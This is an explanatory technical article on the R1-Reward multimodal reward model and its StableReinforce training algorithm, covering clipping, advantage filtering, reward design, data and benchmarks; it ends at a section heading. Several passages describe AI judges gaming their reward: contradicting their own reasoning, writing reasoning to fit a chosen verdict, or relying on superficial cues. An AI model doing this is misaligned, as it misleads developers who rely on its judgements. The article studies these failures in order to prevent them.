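# R1-Reward and StableReinforce: training multimodal reward models with reinforcement learning

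## What is R1-Reward, and what problem was it built to solve?

R1-Reward is an AI model that judges the answers of other AI models. It takes a question with an image or video and two candidate answers, writes a comparison of the answers, and picks the better one. It has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and its developers started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that handles images and text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *R1-Reward*, along with StableReinforce, the variant of reinforcement learning they devised to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

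Yi-Fan Zhang, the first author, is at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA). The co-authors come from CASIA, Tsinghua University, Nanjing University and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Zhang and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 5 May 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. The arXiv listing names 16 authors, and the revised manuscript and conference version add Di Zhang and Guorui Zhou. The Hugging Face release page, *Training Multimodal Reward Model Through Stable Reinforcement Learning*, provides the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, along with the data for the reinforcement learning stage and code for running R1-Reward and two older reward models on three benchmarks.

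### What reward models are for

Developers need reward models because simple programs can't check the answers to most requests. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't check whether a description of a photograph is accurate and useful. People can judge this, but they are slow. For *MM-RLHF*, a project with the same first author as R1-Reward, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) employed more than 50 annotators for two months to build a dataset of 120,000 preference pairs. Each image question with long answers took the annotators over eight minutes on average. A reward model learns from judgements like these and can then make new ones without further human work.

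Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, used one multimodal reward model in three ways. They trained a chat model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the training signal. They had the chat model write several answers to the same prompt and kept the highest-scoring one (best-of-N). They also searched existing training data for low-scoring items, which often contained hallucinations, empty answers or text that did not match the picture. Reward models also serve as graders in open-ended evaluations, where there is no fixed answer to compare against.

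The reward model's mistakes affect all four uses. If it gives longer answers higher scores, for instance, a chat model trained on those scores will tend to become long-winded. To avoid this, Zang and colleagues removed training pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the other.

### The pairwise loss

The classic reward model gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a number, $r(x,y)$. Its training data are preference pairs, and training minimises

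$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability the model gives to the labelled preference. If the model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the gap is 1.0, $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, $\sigma(-1.0)$ is about 0.27 and the loss rises to about 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap and the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

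### Three designs

Zang and colleagues' model, IXC-2.5-Reward, is a scalar reward model. They took a vision-language model and replaced its final layer, which turns internal activations into words, with a small "score head" that outputs one number. They froze the parts that process images and trained the rest with the pairwise loss. A model like this is fast because it needs only one pass over each answer, but it gives no reason for its score.

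MM-RLHF-Reward, from the MM-RLHF project, writes a critique of each answer and then uses it to score the answer. It keeps the model's text-output layer and adds a score head beside it. Its training loss is the sum of a term for reproducing a reference critique and a term for ranking a pair of answers correctly. GPT-4o produced the reference critiques by expanding annotators' short notes. The score head uses these reference critiques during training, but only the model's own critiques when the model is in use.

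The results suggest that the quality of the written evaluation matters a good deal. The team measured accuracy strictly, as the share of questions on which the model ranks every pair of answers correctly. A score head alone reached about 50%. Training on the annotators' own notes added 5%, and training on the expanded notes brought the gain over the baseline to 17%. When the team supplied human critiques at test time, accuracy reached roughly 90%. That figure is best read as a ceiling, because a human critique of an answer usually reveals what the human thought of it. The test set had only 170 pairs.

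A generative reward model has no score head and writes its verdict instead. Any capable chat model can do this if prompted, but the result then depends heavily on how well the model follows instructions. In *RM-R1*, a text-only project from the same month as R1-Reward, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe scalar models as often effective but opaque, and generative models as easier to inspect but often too superficial in their reasoning to judge well. R1-Reward is a generative model built on the idea that reinforcement learning could improve the reasoning enough to make a score head unnecessary.

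| Model | Output | Sees both answers at once? |
|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | One number per answer | No |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | A critique and a number per answer | No |
| R1-Reward | A written comparison, then "1" or "2" | Yes |

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical consequences of this design choice for text models. A scalar model returns the same number on every run, while a generative model can produce different verdicts, so a user can sample several and take the majority. But a model that only compares pairs cannot grade a single answer. To find the best of eight answers, R1-Reward needs seven comparisons in a knockout, or 28 if every answer is compared with every other, and each comparison includes about a page of reasoning. IXC-2.5-Reward needs eight short passes.

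### Judging as a task with a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning had recently worked well on mathematics problems, where a rule can compare the model's final answer with the known one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the best-known case and inspired R1-Reward. Zhang and colleagues observed that a preference pair can be treated like a mathematics problem, with the question and the two answers as the problem and the label as the solution.

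Their prompt instructs the model to compare the two responses side by side inside a pair of tags marked "think", and then to write one digit inside a pair of tags marked "answer": 1 if the first response is better, 2 if the second is. It rules out ties. The model earns a formatting reward for using the tags properly and a result reward when its digit matches the label. (StableReinforce adds a third reward, for agreement between the reasoning and the digit.)

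One of the paper's examples shows this. The image is a table of how often the members of a science club went to the zoo, and the question is how many went fewer than two times. Fourteen members never went and five went once, so the answer is 19. R1-Reward first interpreted the question as being about members who never went. It then wrote that it was re-reading the question, corrected itself, and added 14 and 5. Both candidate responses also gave 19. The model could not declare a tie, so it chose the second response because it explained its steps more fully.

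This set-up makes training data easy to obtain, because any collection of preference pairs will do and nobody has to write example reasoning for the reinforcement learning stage. However, a correct digit is rather weak evidence that the reasoning before it was good, since a guess between two answers is right half the time, while a guess on a mathematics problem is nearly always wrong. Training will therefore sometimes reinforce bad reasoning that happened to end in the right digit.

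### PPO and Reinforce++

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. In most of the literature, a separate reward model scores the policy's outputs, but here the reward model is itself the policy. It generates a judgement token by token (a token is a word or part of one), the rules score the finished judgement, and the algorithm adjusts the probability of each token.

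Two quantities determine the adjustment. The advantage, $A_t$, measures how much better or worse the output scored than the average. The probability ratio, $\rho_t$, is the probability that the current policy gives a token divided by the probability that the earlier policy gave it when it produced the text. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm from 2017, maximises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\Big),$$

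where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the allowed band with the nearest edge of the band.

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. With an advantage of +1, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. That value stays the same if the probability rises further, so the algorithm stops pushing it up. With an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is the unclipped −1.5, so the algorithm keeps pushing the probability down. This is sensible for a token that has become more likely in a bad output, but it also means that nothing limits the term when the ratio is very large. StableReinforce addresses this weakness, as well as extreme advantages and reasoning that contradicts the verdict.

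PPO normally needs a second network, the critic, to estimate advantages, which takes memory and computation. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps PPO's clipped objective but drops the critic. To compute advantages, it subtracts from each reward a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, then normalises the results by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Ignoring the penalty, four judgements with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. With rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, the three correct judgements get about +0.58 each and the wrong one about −1.73.

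The main alternative without a critic is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and normalises their rewards within that small group. Hu and colleagues argue that a group of four or eight gives too noisy an estimate and encourages overfitting. In one of their tests, they trained both algorithms on only 30 competition mathematics problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the next year's competition, while Reinforce++ reached 71% and 2.5%. On general chat the two scored about the same, at 46.8 and 46.7. Zhang and colleagues started from Reinforce++ because they considered it more stable than GRPO and faster than PPO. But they set the initial weight of the drift penalty to 0, so their training began without one of the restraints that Hu and colleagues had built in.

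### Was it the first reward model trained this way?

In the arXiv version, Zhang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, "no work has yet explored" whether reinforcement learning can carry over to reward modelling. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Liu and colleagues had explored it a month earlier with DeepSeek-GRM, a text-only reward model with 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own grading principles, critiques each answer against them and gives each a score from 1 to 10. After a round of supervised training, the team trained it using GRPO, with a reward of +1 if the answer labelled best received the highest score and −1 if not. The R1-Reward paper cites this work only in its conclusion, as an example of more advanced ways to use repeated sampling.

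*JudgeLRM*, also text-only and from April 2025, is even closer to R1-Reward. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question and two answers, had it reason inside "think" tags and put its conclusion inside "answer" tags, and trained it by GRPO with rule-based rewards. The main difference in format is that JudgeLRM scores each answer from 1 to 10, while R1-Reward picks answer 1 or 2. The largest part of JudgeLRM's reward, 2 points, depends on ranking the two answers in the same order as the label.

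JudgeLRM also offers some evidence that reinforcement learning suits the task. Across five categories of question, supervised training helped less, and reinforcement learning had a larger advantage over it, where more of the questions required reasoning to judge. Five data points are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the motivation for R1-Reward.

RM-R1 was trained similarly to R1-Reward but appeared too late to count as a precedent. It first learned to imitate reasoning from stronger models, then was trained using GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its results give some reason for caution about small models like R1-Reward, which has 7 billion parameters. The best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 81.5 on three text benchmarks, ahead of the best scalar model at 78.8. The better of its two 7-billion versions averaged 73.9, behind an 8-billion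 scalar model at 77.5. The models had different training data, so the comparison is imperfect.

The sentence about novelty comes in a passage on multimodal models, and the authors may have meant it only for those. The claim is much better supported in that narrower sense. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, which came out the same month, also described reinforcement learning for multimodal reward models as still under exploration. Their model, UnifiedReward-Think, learns the reasoning format from GPT-4o's examples, then trains by GRPO on the pairs it had judged wrongly, with one reward for format and one for accuracy. It judges generated images and video as well as answers to questions.

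Later work gives R1-Reward this more limited credit. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) lists it beside RM-R1 as a reasoning reward model in the line of DeepSeek-R1, and names the multimodal setting and the stabilised algorithm as its contributions. *MSRL*, a 2026 paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, treats reinforcement learning on preference labels as an existing method for multimodal reward models. It tries to reduce the method's dependence on expensive multimodal data by training the judging skill on text first, then transferring it to images. If the skill transfers that way, the text-only precedents were closer to R1-Reward than the difference in inputs suggests, and more of R1-Reward's originality lies in StableReinforce.

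## How does StableReinforce change the loss, the advantages and the reward?

StableReinforce is Reinforce++ with a limit on the probability ratio (pre-CLIP), a filter on the advantages and an extra term in the reward.

### The loss

PPO's clipping leaves the loss uncapped when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large. Training code stores probabilities as natural logarithms and recovers the ratio by subtracting and exponentiating:

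$$\rho_t = \exp\big(\log \pi_{\text{current}} - \log \pi_{\text{earlier}}\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four made-up tokens, each with a current log-probability of −0.1 (a probability of about 90%). The table adds the results under pre-CLIP and under dual-clip PPO, an older fix discussed below.

| Token | Earlier log-probability | Ratio | Advantage | PPO loss | With pre-CLIP | With dual-clip |
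|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 19,930 | −1.0 | 19,930 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1.1 | +0.5 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| 4 | −5 | 134 | −0.5 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 1.5 |

Token 1 has gone from a probability of about 0.005% to 90%, in an output that scored worse than average. The difference in log-probability is 9.9, so the ratio is $e^{9.9}$, or about 19,930. The gradient has the same problem as the loss, because it weights each token by the ratio times the advantage. Nearly the whole update would go towards making token 1 less likely.

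On the first update after the model generates a batch, the current and earlier policies are identical, so every ratio is exactly 1. Ratios drift only on later updates from the same batch. Zhang and colleagues generated judgements in batches of 256 and updated the model on 128 at a time, so at least half of each batch came from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained. They also point out that many recent methods, including theirs, drop the penalty for drifting from a reference model, which lets ratios grow faster.

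Some independent evidence suggests that clipping is the right part of the loss to work on. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) separates two uses of the ratio, correcting for out-of-date data and deciding which tokens to clip. Training became unstable without the clipping, while removing the correction hardly affected stability in common training settings.

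Pre-CLIP limits the difference in log-probability to between $\log 0.001$ and $\log 1000$, or about ±6.9, before exponentiating. Token 1's loss falls to 1,000, which still counts toward the reported loss. But its gradient falls to zero, because the clipped value doesn't change when the model's probabilities do, so the token has no effect on training. Token 4 is well inside the limits and is unchanged. It now accounts for about 98% of the remaining gradient weight.

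One odd consequence is that a token with a ratio of 999 and an advantage of −1 has its probability pushed down with a weight of 999, while a token with the same advantage and a ratio of 1,001 isn't pushed down at all. The other cases hardly matter, because PPO already clips high ratios when the advantage is positive and low ratios when it is negative, and a ratio below 0.001 with a positive advantage carries almost no weight.

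Pre-CLIP also prevents overflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of any number above about 88 is infinite, and one infinite ratio can turn the whole loss into "not a number" (NaN). Preventing this is the only benefit of limiting the logarithm instead of the ratio, since the two are otherwise mathematically the same. Zhang and colleagues describe limiting the value before the exponential as a fundamental difference from other methods, which seems right for numerical safety but not for the size of the updates.

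#### Other ways to limit the ratio

The same failure was known more than five years earlier. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent at Tencent to play the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their training data came from many versions of the policy, some of them quite different from the current one. They noted that a huge ratio with a negative advantage defeats PPO's clipping, and proposed dual-clip PPO, which for negative advantages uses

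$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_t\big),\ cA_t\Big), \qquad c = 3.$$

Dual-clip stops the loss from growing once the ratio reaches 3. In the example, it removes tokens 1 and 4 from the update. Ye and colleagues' agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches against human players, but they did not test dual-clip separately from their other techniques, so the record is only weak evidence that dual-clip helps.

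Liu and Chen (2026) tested more directly how tight the limit should be in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*. They examined the four combinations of positive or negative advantage and high or low ratio, and confirmed that only a negative advantage with a high ratio is unbounded. Their method caps the ratio at 1.2 in that case and adds a floor for positive advantages. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 20.7% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, against 17.5% with ordinary GRPO. The method also beat dual-clip with $c = 3$. Mathematics is a different task from judging answers, but the result suggests that 1,000 is a very loose limit. Zhang and colleagues report that their method is fairly insensitive to the exact value, as one would expect if few ratios come near it.

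Some current software uses both kinds of limit. To guard against overflow, the standard PPO loss in verl, an open-source library for training language models, first limits the difference in log-probability to ±20, which allows ratios up to about 485 million. It then applies dual-clip, with $c = 3$ by default, to control the update. StableReinforce uses a single limit for both purposes.

Zhang and colleagues group DAPO and TOPR among methods that mainly adjust PPO's $\epsilon$. This is a fair description of DAPO, a reinforcement learning system for language models that sets the upper and lower clipping limits separately. The separate limits can let the probability of rare tokens in good outputs rise further. But when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large, PPO's minimum still selects the unclipped term. The description fits TOPR less well. According to the textbook *Reinforcement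 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), TOPR computes one ratio for a whole output and caps it at 1 when the reward is negative. Pre-CLIP is also meant to fix the negative case, but TOPR's limit is much tighter.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced CISPO, which limits each token's weight by capping the ratio but keeps a gradient for every token. The MiniMax team had found that PPO-style clipping removed high-ratio tokens after the first update, and they wanted the model to keep learning from them. A similar rule with a cap of 1,000 would still push token 1 down, with a weight of 1,000.

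### The advantages

Choosing between "1" and "2" is easy to learn, and Zhang and colleagues observed that late in training most verdicts in a batch were correct. The batch standard deviation is then very small, so when Reinforce++ divides by it, the few remaining errors get advantages of very large magnitude.

The paper's example is a batch of 256 judgements, with 255 rewards of 1 and one reward of 0. The mean is 255/256, or about 0.996, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.996 \times 0.004}$, or about 0.062. The wrong judgement therefore gets an advantage of $-0.996/0.062$, or about −16, and each correct judgement gets about +0.06.

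The general rule follows from the same formula. If a share $p$ of the rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives these expressions for the small groups used in GRPO, and the algebra is the same for a whole batch. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) adds that the advantages of the right answers and those of the wrong answers always have equal and opposite sums, so in the batch of 256, one error counts as much as the 255 correct verdicts combined.

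StableReinforce's advantage filter sets any advantage larger than 3 in size to zero. By the formula above, it zeroes the advantage of a wrong verdict when $p/(1-p) > 9$, that is, when accuracy in the batch is above 90%. This threshold is derived from the formula, and Zhang and colleagues don't report it. The table compares the filter with capping the advantage at −3 and with leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does.

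| Share correct | Right verdict, normalised | Wrong verdict, normalised | Wrong, after the filter | Wrong, capped | Wrong, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 75% | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −0.75 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −0.90 |
| 95% | +0.23 | −4.36 | 0 | −3.00 | −0.95 |
| 255 of 256 | +0.06 | −15.97 | 0 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

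The change at 90% accuracy is abrupt. In a batch of 256 with 26 errors, each error has an advantage of about −2.97 and counts fully. With 25 errors, each has an advantage of about −3.04 and none counts, so the model trains only on verdicts it already gets right.

The filter works against a useful property of normalisation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation makes training concentrate on rare outcomes: successes when the model mostly fails, and failures when it mostly succeeds. The filter preserves this property up to 90% accuracy and removes it completely above that. This can be defended, because preference labels are noisy and the one "error" among 256 judgements may well be a labelling mistake. But the filter discards that error whether the label is wrong or the question is hard.

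R1-Reward's actual reward has more than two levels, so the 90% threshold is only approximate. It is still exactly 90% if every correct verdict earns 2.0 and every wrong one 0.5, because normalisation removes the scale, but it changes when correct verdicts earn different rewards. If 92% of verdicts are correct but half of those earn only 1.5 because their reasoning contradicts them, the wrong verdicts have an advantage of about −2.8, and the filter keeps them even though more than 90% of verdicts are correct. The filter can also remove the penalty for contradictory reasoning. If 95% of verdicts earn 2.0 and the other 5% earn 1.5 because their reasoning contradicts them, those 5% have an advantage of −4.36 and the filter drops them.

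Capping advantages at 3 would avoid most of this. An error would still have a negative advantage and a fairly strong weight, but it could not dominate the batch. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) goes further and caps the product of ratio and advantage, because that product determines the size of the update. StableReinforce limits the ratio to 1,000 and the advantage to 3 separately, so their product can still approach 3,000.

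Zhang and colleagues object that in Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, extreme values can dominate when the original variance is high. This objection seems weak for their task, where rewards run only from 0 to 2, so no advantage could exceed 2. Smaller updates are a more practical drawback. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* calculates that leaving out the division shrinks the advantage by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of 8, and up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. A higher learning rate could make up for some of that.

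### The reward

The third failure is that the model's answer can contradict its reasoning. During training, Zhang and colleagues often saw reasoning that concluded response 2 was better, followed by the answer "1". If "1" matched the label, the model received full reward, which reinforced the contradiction. They worried that the model would learn to treat the reasoning as irrelevant, or fill it with repetition or noise.

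Their remedy is to have a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, check whether the reasoning agrees with the verdict. This is the same model that R1-Reward started from. The total reward is

$$\text{Result} \times (1 + 0.5 \times \text{Consistency}) + 0.5 \times \text{Format},$$

where each component is 1 or 0. The table compares this with a plain sum using the same weights. It assumes that a judgement without proper tags has no readable verdict and earns nothing.

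| Verdict | Reasoning agrees with it? | Proper tags? | StableReinforce | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Right | No | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None readable | – | No | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the consistency term by the result gives a different reward from a plain sum only when a wrong verdict follows from its reasoning. In that case, multiplying adds nothing, while a plain sum would add 0.5, so the model could raise its reward by becoming more consistent without becoming more accurate.

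The bonus is fairly small, though. Suppose the model has written reasoning in favour of response 2, but the label is 1 with probability $q$. Answering "1" earns $0.5 + q$ on average, and answering "2" earns $2 - 1.5q$, so contradicting the reasoning earns more when $q$ is above 60%. Without any consistency reward, the threshold would be 50%, and with the plain sum it would be 75%. Multiplication therefore protects accuracy better than the plain sum does, but encourages consistency less. The highest reward still goes to a correct verdict with matching reasoning, but the model can get it by choosing the verdict first and writing reasoning to fit.

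#### Agreement is not soundness

A check for agreement can't catch this, and it can't catch bad reasons either. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often text-only judges reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They took human preference judgements with written explanations and had GPT-5 break each explanation into separate points. The judge being tested then listed its own reasons, and another model matched them one-to-one with the human ones. The share of human points that the judge recovered is its "rationale consistency". (Despite the similar name, this is a different thing from StableReinforce's consistency reward.)

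In one of their cases, the task was to write advertisements for a product called Tips in under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same response as the human expert. o3 checked the lengths, noticed that the other response left out the product's name, and made three of the expert's four points. o3-mini praised the preferred response's emojis and its description of itself as "Under 100 Characters", and made none of the expert's points. Both models would have earned StableReinforce's full 2.0, because each one's reasoning supported its verdict. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only around 0.4 on that measure.

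Training on verdicts alone seems to make this worse. Wang and colleagues trained judges by GRPO with either a reward for the correct verdict only or that reward multiplied by a score for matching the human reasons. With the verdict-only reward, rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 37% and one-sided praise almost disappeared. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the combined reward also gave higher average accuracy on two benchmarks, at 82.9% against 76.8%.

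These results need some caution because the combined reward trained the judges on nearly the same measure that the researchers then reported. On creative writing, which was outside the training data, rationale consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. A judge may also have good reasons that the human annotator didn't write down. The experiment doesn't show how much R1-Reward's reasoning deteriorated, if it did, because the verdict-only judges had no agreement check like StableReinforce's. But one-sided praise of the winning response would easily pass such a check.

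Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the judges began to give verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues saw the same failure when they rewarded the verdicts alone. This supports multiplying the two parts of the reward. The main difference is that Wang and colleagues' second factor requires expensive human explanations, while StableReinforce's requires only another model.

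Bad reasoning matters most when developers use the reward model to train other models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reward models pick the right answer with reasoning that doesn't match a reference judgement. It found that the soundness of the reasoning helps predict the results of later training, even after accounting for label accuracy. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a chat model scored 69% on creative writing when trained with their combined-reward judge, against 62% with the verdict-only judge.

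### The training curves

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, training with plain Reinforce++ collapsed at around step 150. The loss became NaN, and the outputs were entirely garbled and ran to the maximum length. Training with StableReinforce stayed stable, and the outputs ended about 15% shorter than the base model's.

The collapse is good evidence that Reinforce++ failed in this set-up. However, the set-up had no drift penalty at the start, and restoring the penalty would have been a simpler remedy to try. The smoother loss curve is weaker evidence because Pre-CLIP and the filter both limit the largest values that can enter the loss. The curve would therefore look smoother even if the model were learning no better.

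It is also unclear which change prevented the collapse. When Zhang and colleagues removed either pre-CLIP or the advantage filter, training became less stable, accuracy fell and the outputs no longer settled at a shorter length, but the model did not collapse. They also found the consistency reward necessary, because without it the models hallucinated so much that stable evaluation was difficult.

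The R1-Reward paper interprets the shorter outputs as a gain in efficiency. This is plausible, since a judge that reaches the same verdict in fewer words takes less compute to run. However, Wang and colleagues found that their verdict-only judges stopped checking evidence and relied on superficial cues while earning nearly the same reward. Output length alone therefore can't show whether a judge has become more efficient or has stopped checking evidence.

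## How was R1-Reward trained, and how well does it judge?

Zhang and colleagues first trained R1-Reward with supervised learning on reasoning that GPT-4o had written, then with reinforcement learning using StableReinforce. Both stages drew on R1-Reward-200K, a collection of about 200,000 preference pairs.

### The preference pairs

A little over half of the pairs come from MM-RLHF, and the rest are 100,000 pairs sampled from four other public datasets. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes how those four datasets were labeled.

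| Dataset | Pairs available | Pairs used | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 105,740 | All | Human annotators |
| VL-Feedback | 80,258 | Part of the 100,000 | GPT-4V |
| RLAIF-V | 74,802 | Part of the 100,000 | AI checks of each answer's faithfulness to the image |
| POVID | 17,184 | Part of the 100,000 | The worse answer is a good description with errors added |
| WildVision-Battle | 10,383 | Part of the 100,000 | Visitors to a public demo site |

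Even if every WildVision pair went into the sample, people supplied at most 56% of the labels.

The MM-RLHF share consists of 41,163 pairs with long answers, 46,281 with short answers, 8,306 multiple-choice pairs and 9,990 safety pairs. It totals fewer than the 120,000 pairs in the full dataset, probably because the list has no video pairs. MM-RLHF suits a judge that isn't allowed to declare a tie, because its annotators broke ties by hand. Zhang and colleagues had them write a correct answer when all the answers to a question were equally poor, and add errors to one when all were equally good.

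The R1-Reward team shuffled the answers so that answer 1 was better in half of the pairs. Otherwise the model could have earned reward by favouring one position.

### The cold start and the hard pairs

Applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct gave poor, unstable results, so Zhang and colleagues began with a cold start. They gave GPT-4o each pair with the prompt R1-Reward would use, and allowed it up to three attempts to reach the labelled verdict. R1-Reward then learned the format and the basic task by imitating GPT-4o's reasoning.

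The team also used the number of attempts to measure difficulty. The reinforcement learning stage used the pairs that GPT-4o got right on the second or third attempt and those it never got right. This measure is crude because the team set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0. At that setting the model always picks the most likely token, so a second attempt mostly repeats the first. The hard set therefore probably consists largely of pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label three times.

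Some of those disagreements will come from wrong labels. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the labels are wrong and that GPT-4o picks the truly better answer 75% of the time. GPT-4o would then disagree with 25% of the correct labels and 75% of the wrong ones, so wrong labels would make up about 14% of the hard set. Any selection of this kind concentrates labelling errors, which strengthens the case for the advantage filter.

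Training R1-Reward required little compute. On four Nvidia H800 chips, the cold start took about 8 hours for one pass through the data, and reinforcement learning took 12 hours for five passes through the hard pairs. That is about 80 chip-hours, not counting GPT-4o's 200,000 or more judgements. Five passes give a model some chance to memorise labels, so high accuracy late in training isn't good evidence of better judgement, which has to be measured on the benchmarks.

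### The scores

The team tested R1-Reward on three benchmarks. The table gives percentages for a single verdict and for the majority of 15 verdicts, beside the best rivals of the time. (The lead was short-lived, since *BaseReward* (2025), a simpler model by the same first author, later scored higher.)

| Benchmark | One verdict | 15 votes | Best rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall accuracy | 71.92 | 76.46 | Gemini 1.5 Pro 67.20; IXC-2.5-Reward 65.80 |
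| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2 | 83.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 71.9 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, accuracy | 80.59 | 86.47 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 82.35; MM-RLHF-Reward 82.00 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc+ | 54.35 | 67.39 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65.22; MM-RLHF-Reward 63.00 |

The abstract, which Zhang and colleagues kept unchanged for ICLR, reports improvements of 8.4% on VL-RewardBench and 14.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. Both figures are relative. The 14.3% is a rise from 71.9 to 82.2, or 10.3 percentage points. The 8.4% is the gain over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 66.31, but the comparison should have been with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored higher. The gain over Gemini is 7.0%, or 4.7 points.

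#### VL-RewardBench

This benchmark has 1,250 pairs: 183 on general requests, 749 on hallucination (whether an answer describes things that aren't in the image) and 318 on reasoning. To make the general and hallucination pairs hard, Li and colleagues ran four small vision-language models on existing preference datasets, kept the 3,785 pairs that all four misjudged, and checked these by hand, which left 932. For the reasoning pairs, they had commercial models answer questions from two recent test sets, and human reviewers verified GPT-4o's draft labels.

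Many models score below the 50% expected from random guessing because of how the pairs were selected. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used to filter the pairs, scored 28.3%. On a random sample of pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%. R1-Reward therefore scored 71.92% on unusually difficult pairs, and its lead of 59 correct verdicts over Gemini 1.5 Pro is large enough to take seriously.

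R1-Reward's scores by category are less reliable than its overall accuracy of 71.92%. They are 63.84% on general requests, 85.71% on hallucination and 64.78% on reasoning, which would give an overall accuracy of 77.2% with the published category sizes. If the categories instead had 484, 448 and 318 pairs, then 309, 384 and 206 correct verdicts would reproduce all three scores and add up to 899 of 1,250, or 71.92%. The scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and IXC-2.5-Reward do fit the published sizes, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have counted about 300 hallucination pairs as general ones when they scored their own model.

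This affects macro accuracy but not overall accuracy. Li and colleagues recommend macro accuracy because the categories are so unequal. R1-Reward's macro accuracy is 71.44% and IXC-2.5-Reward's is 70.00%, but the two averages appear to use different categories, so the 1.4-point gap is little evidence that R1-Reward judges better.

#### Multimodal RewardBench

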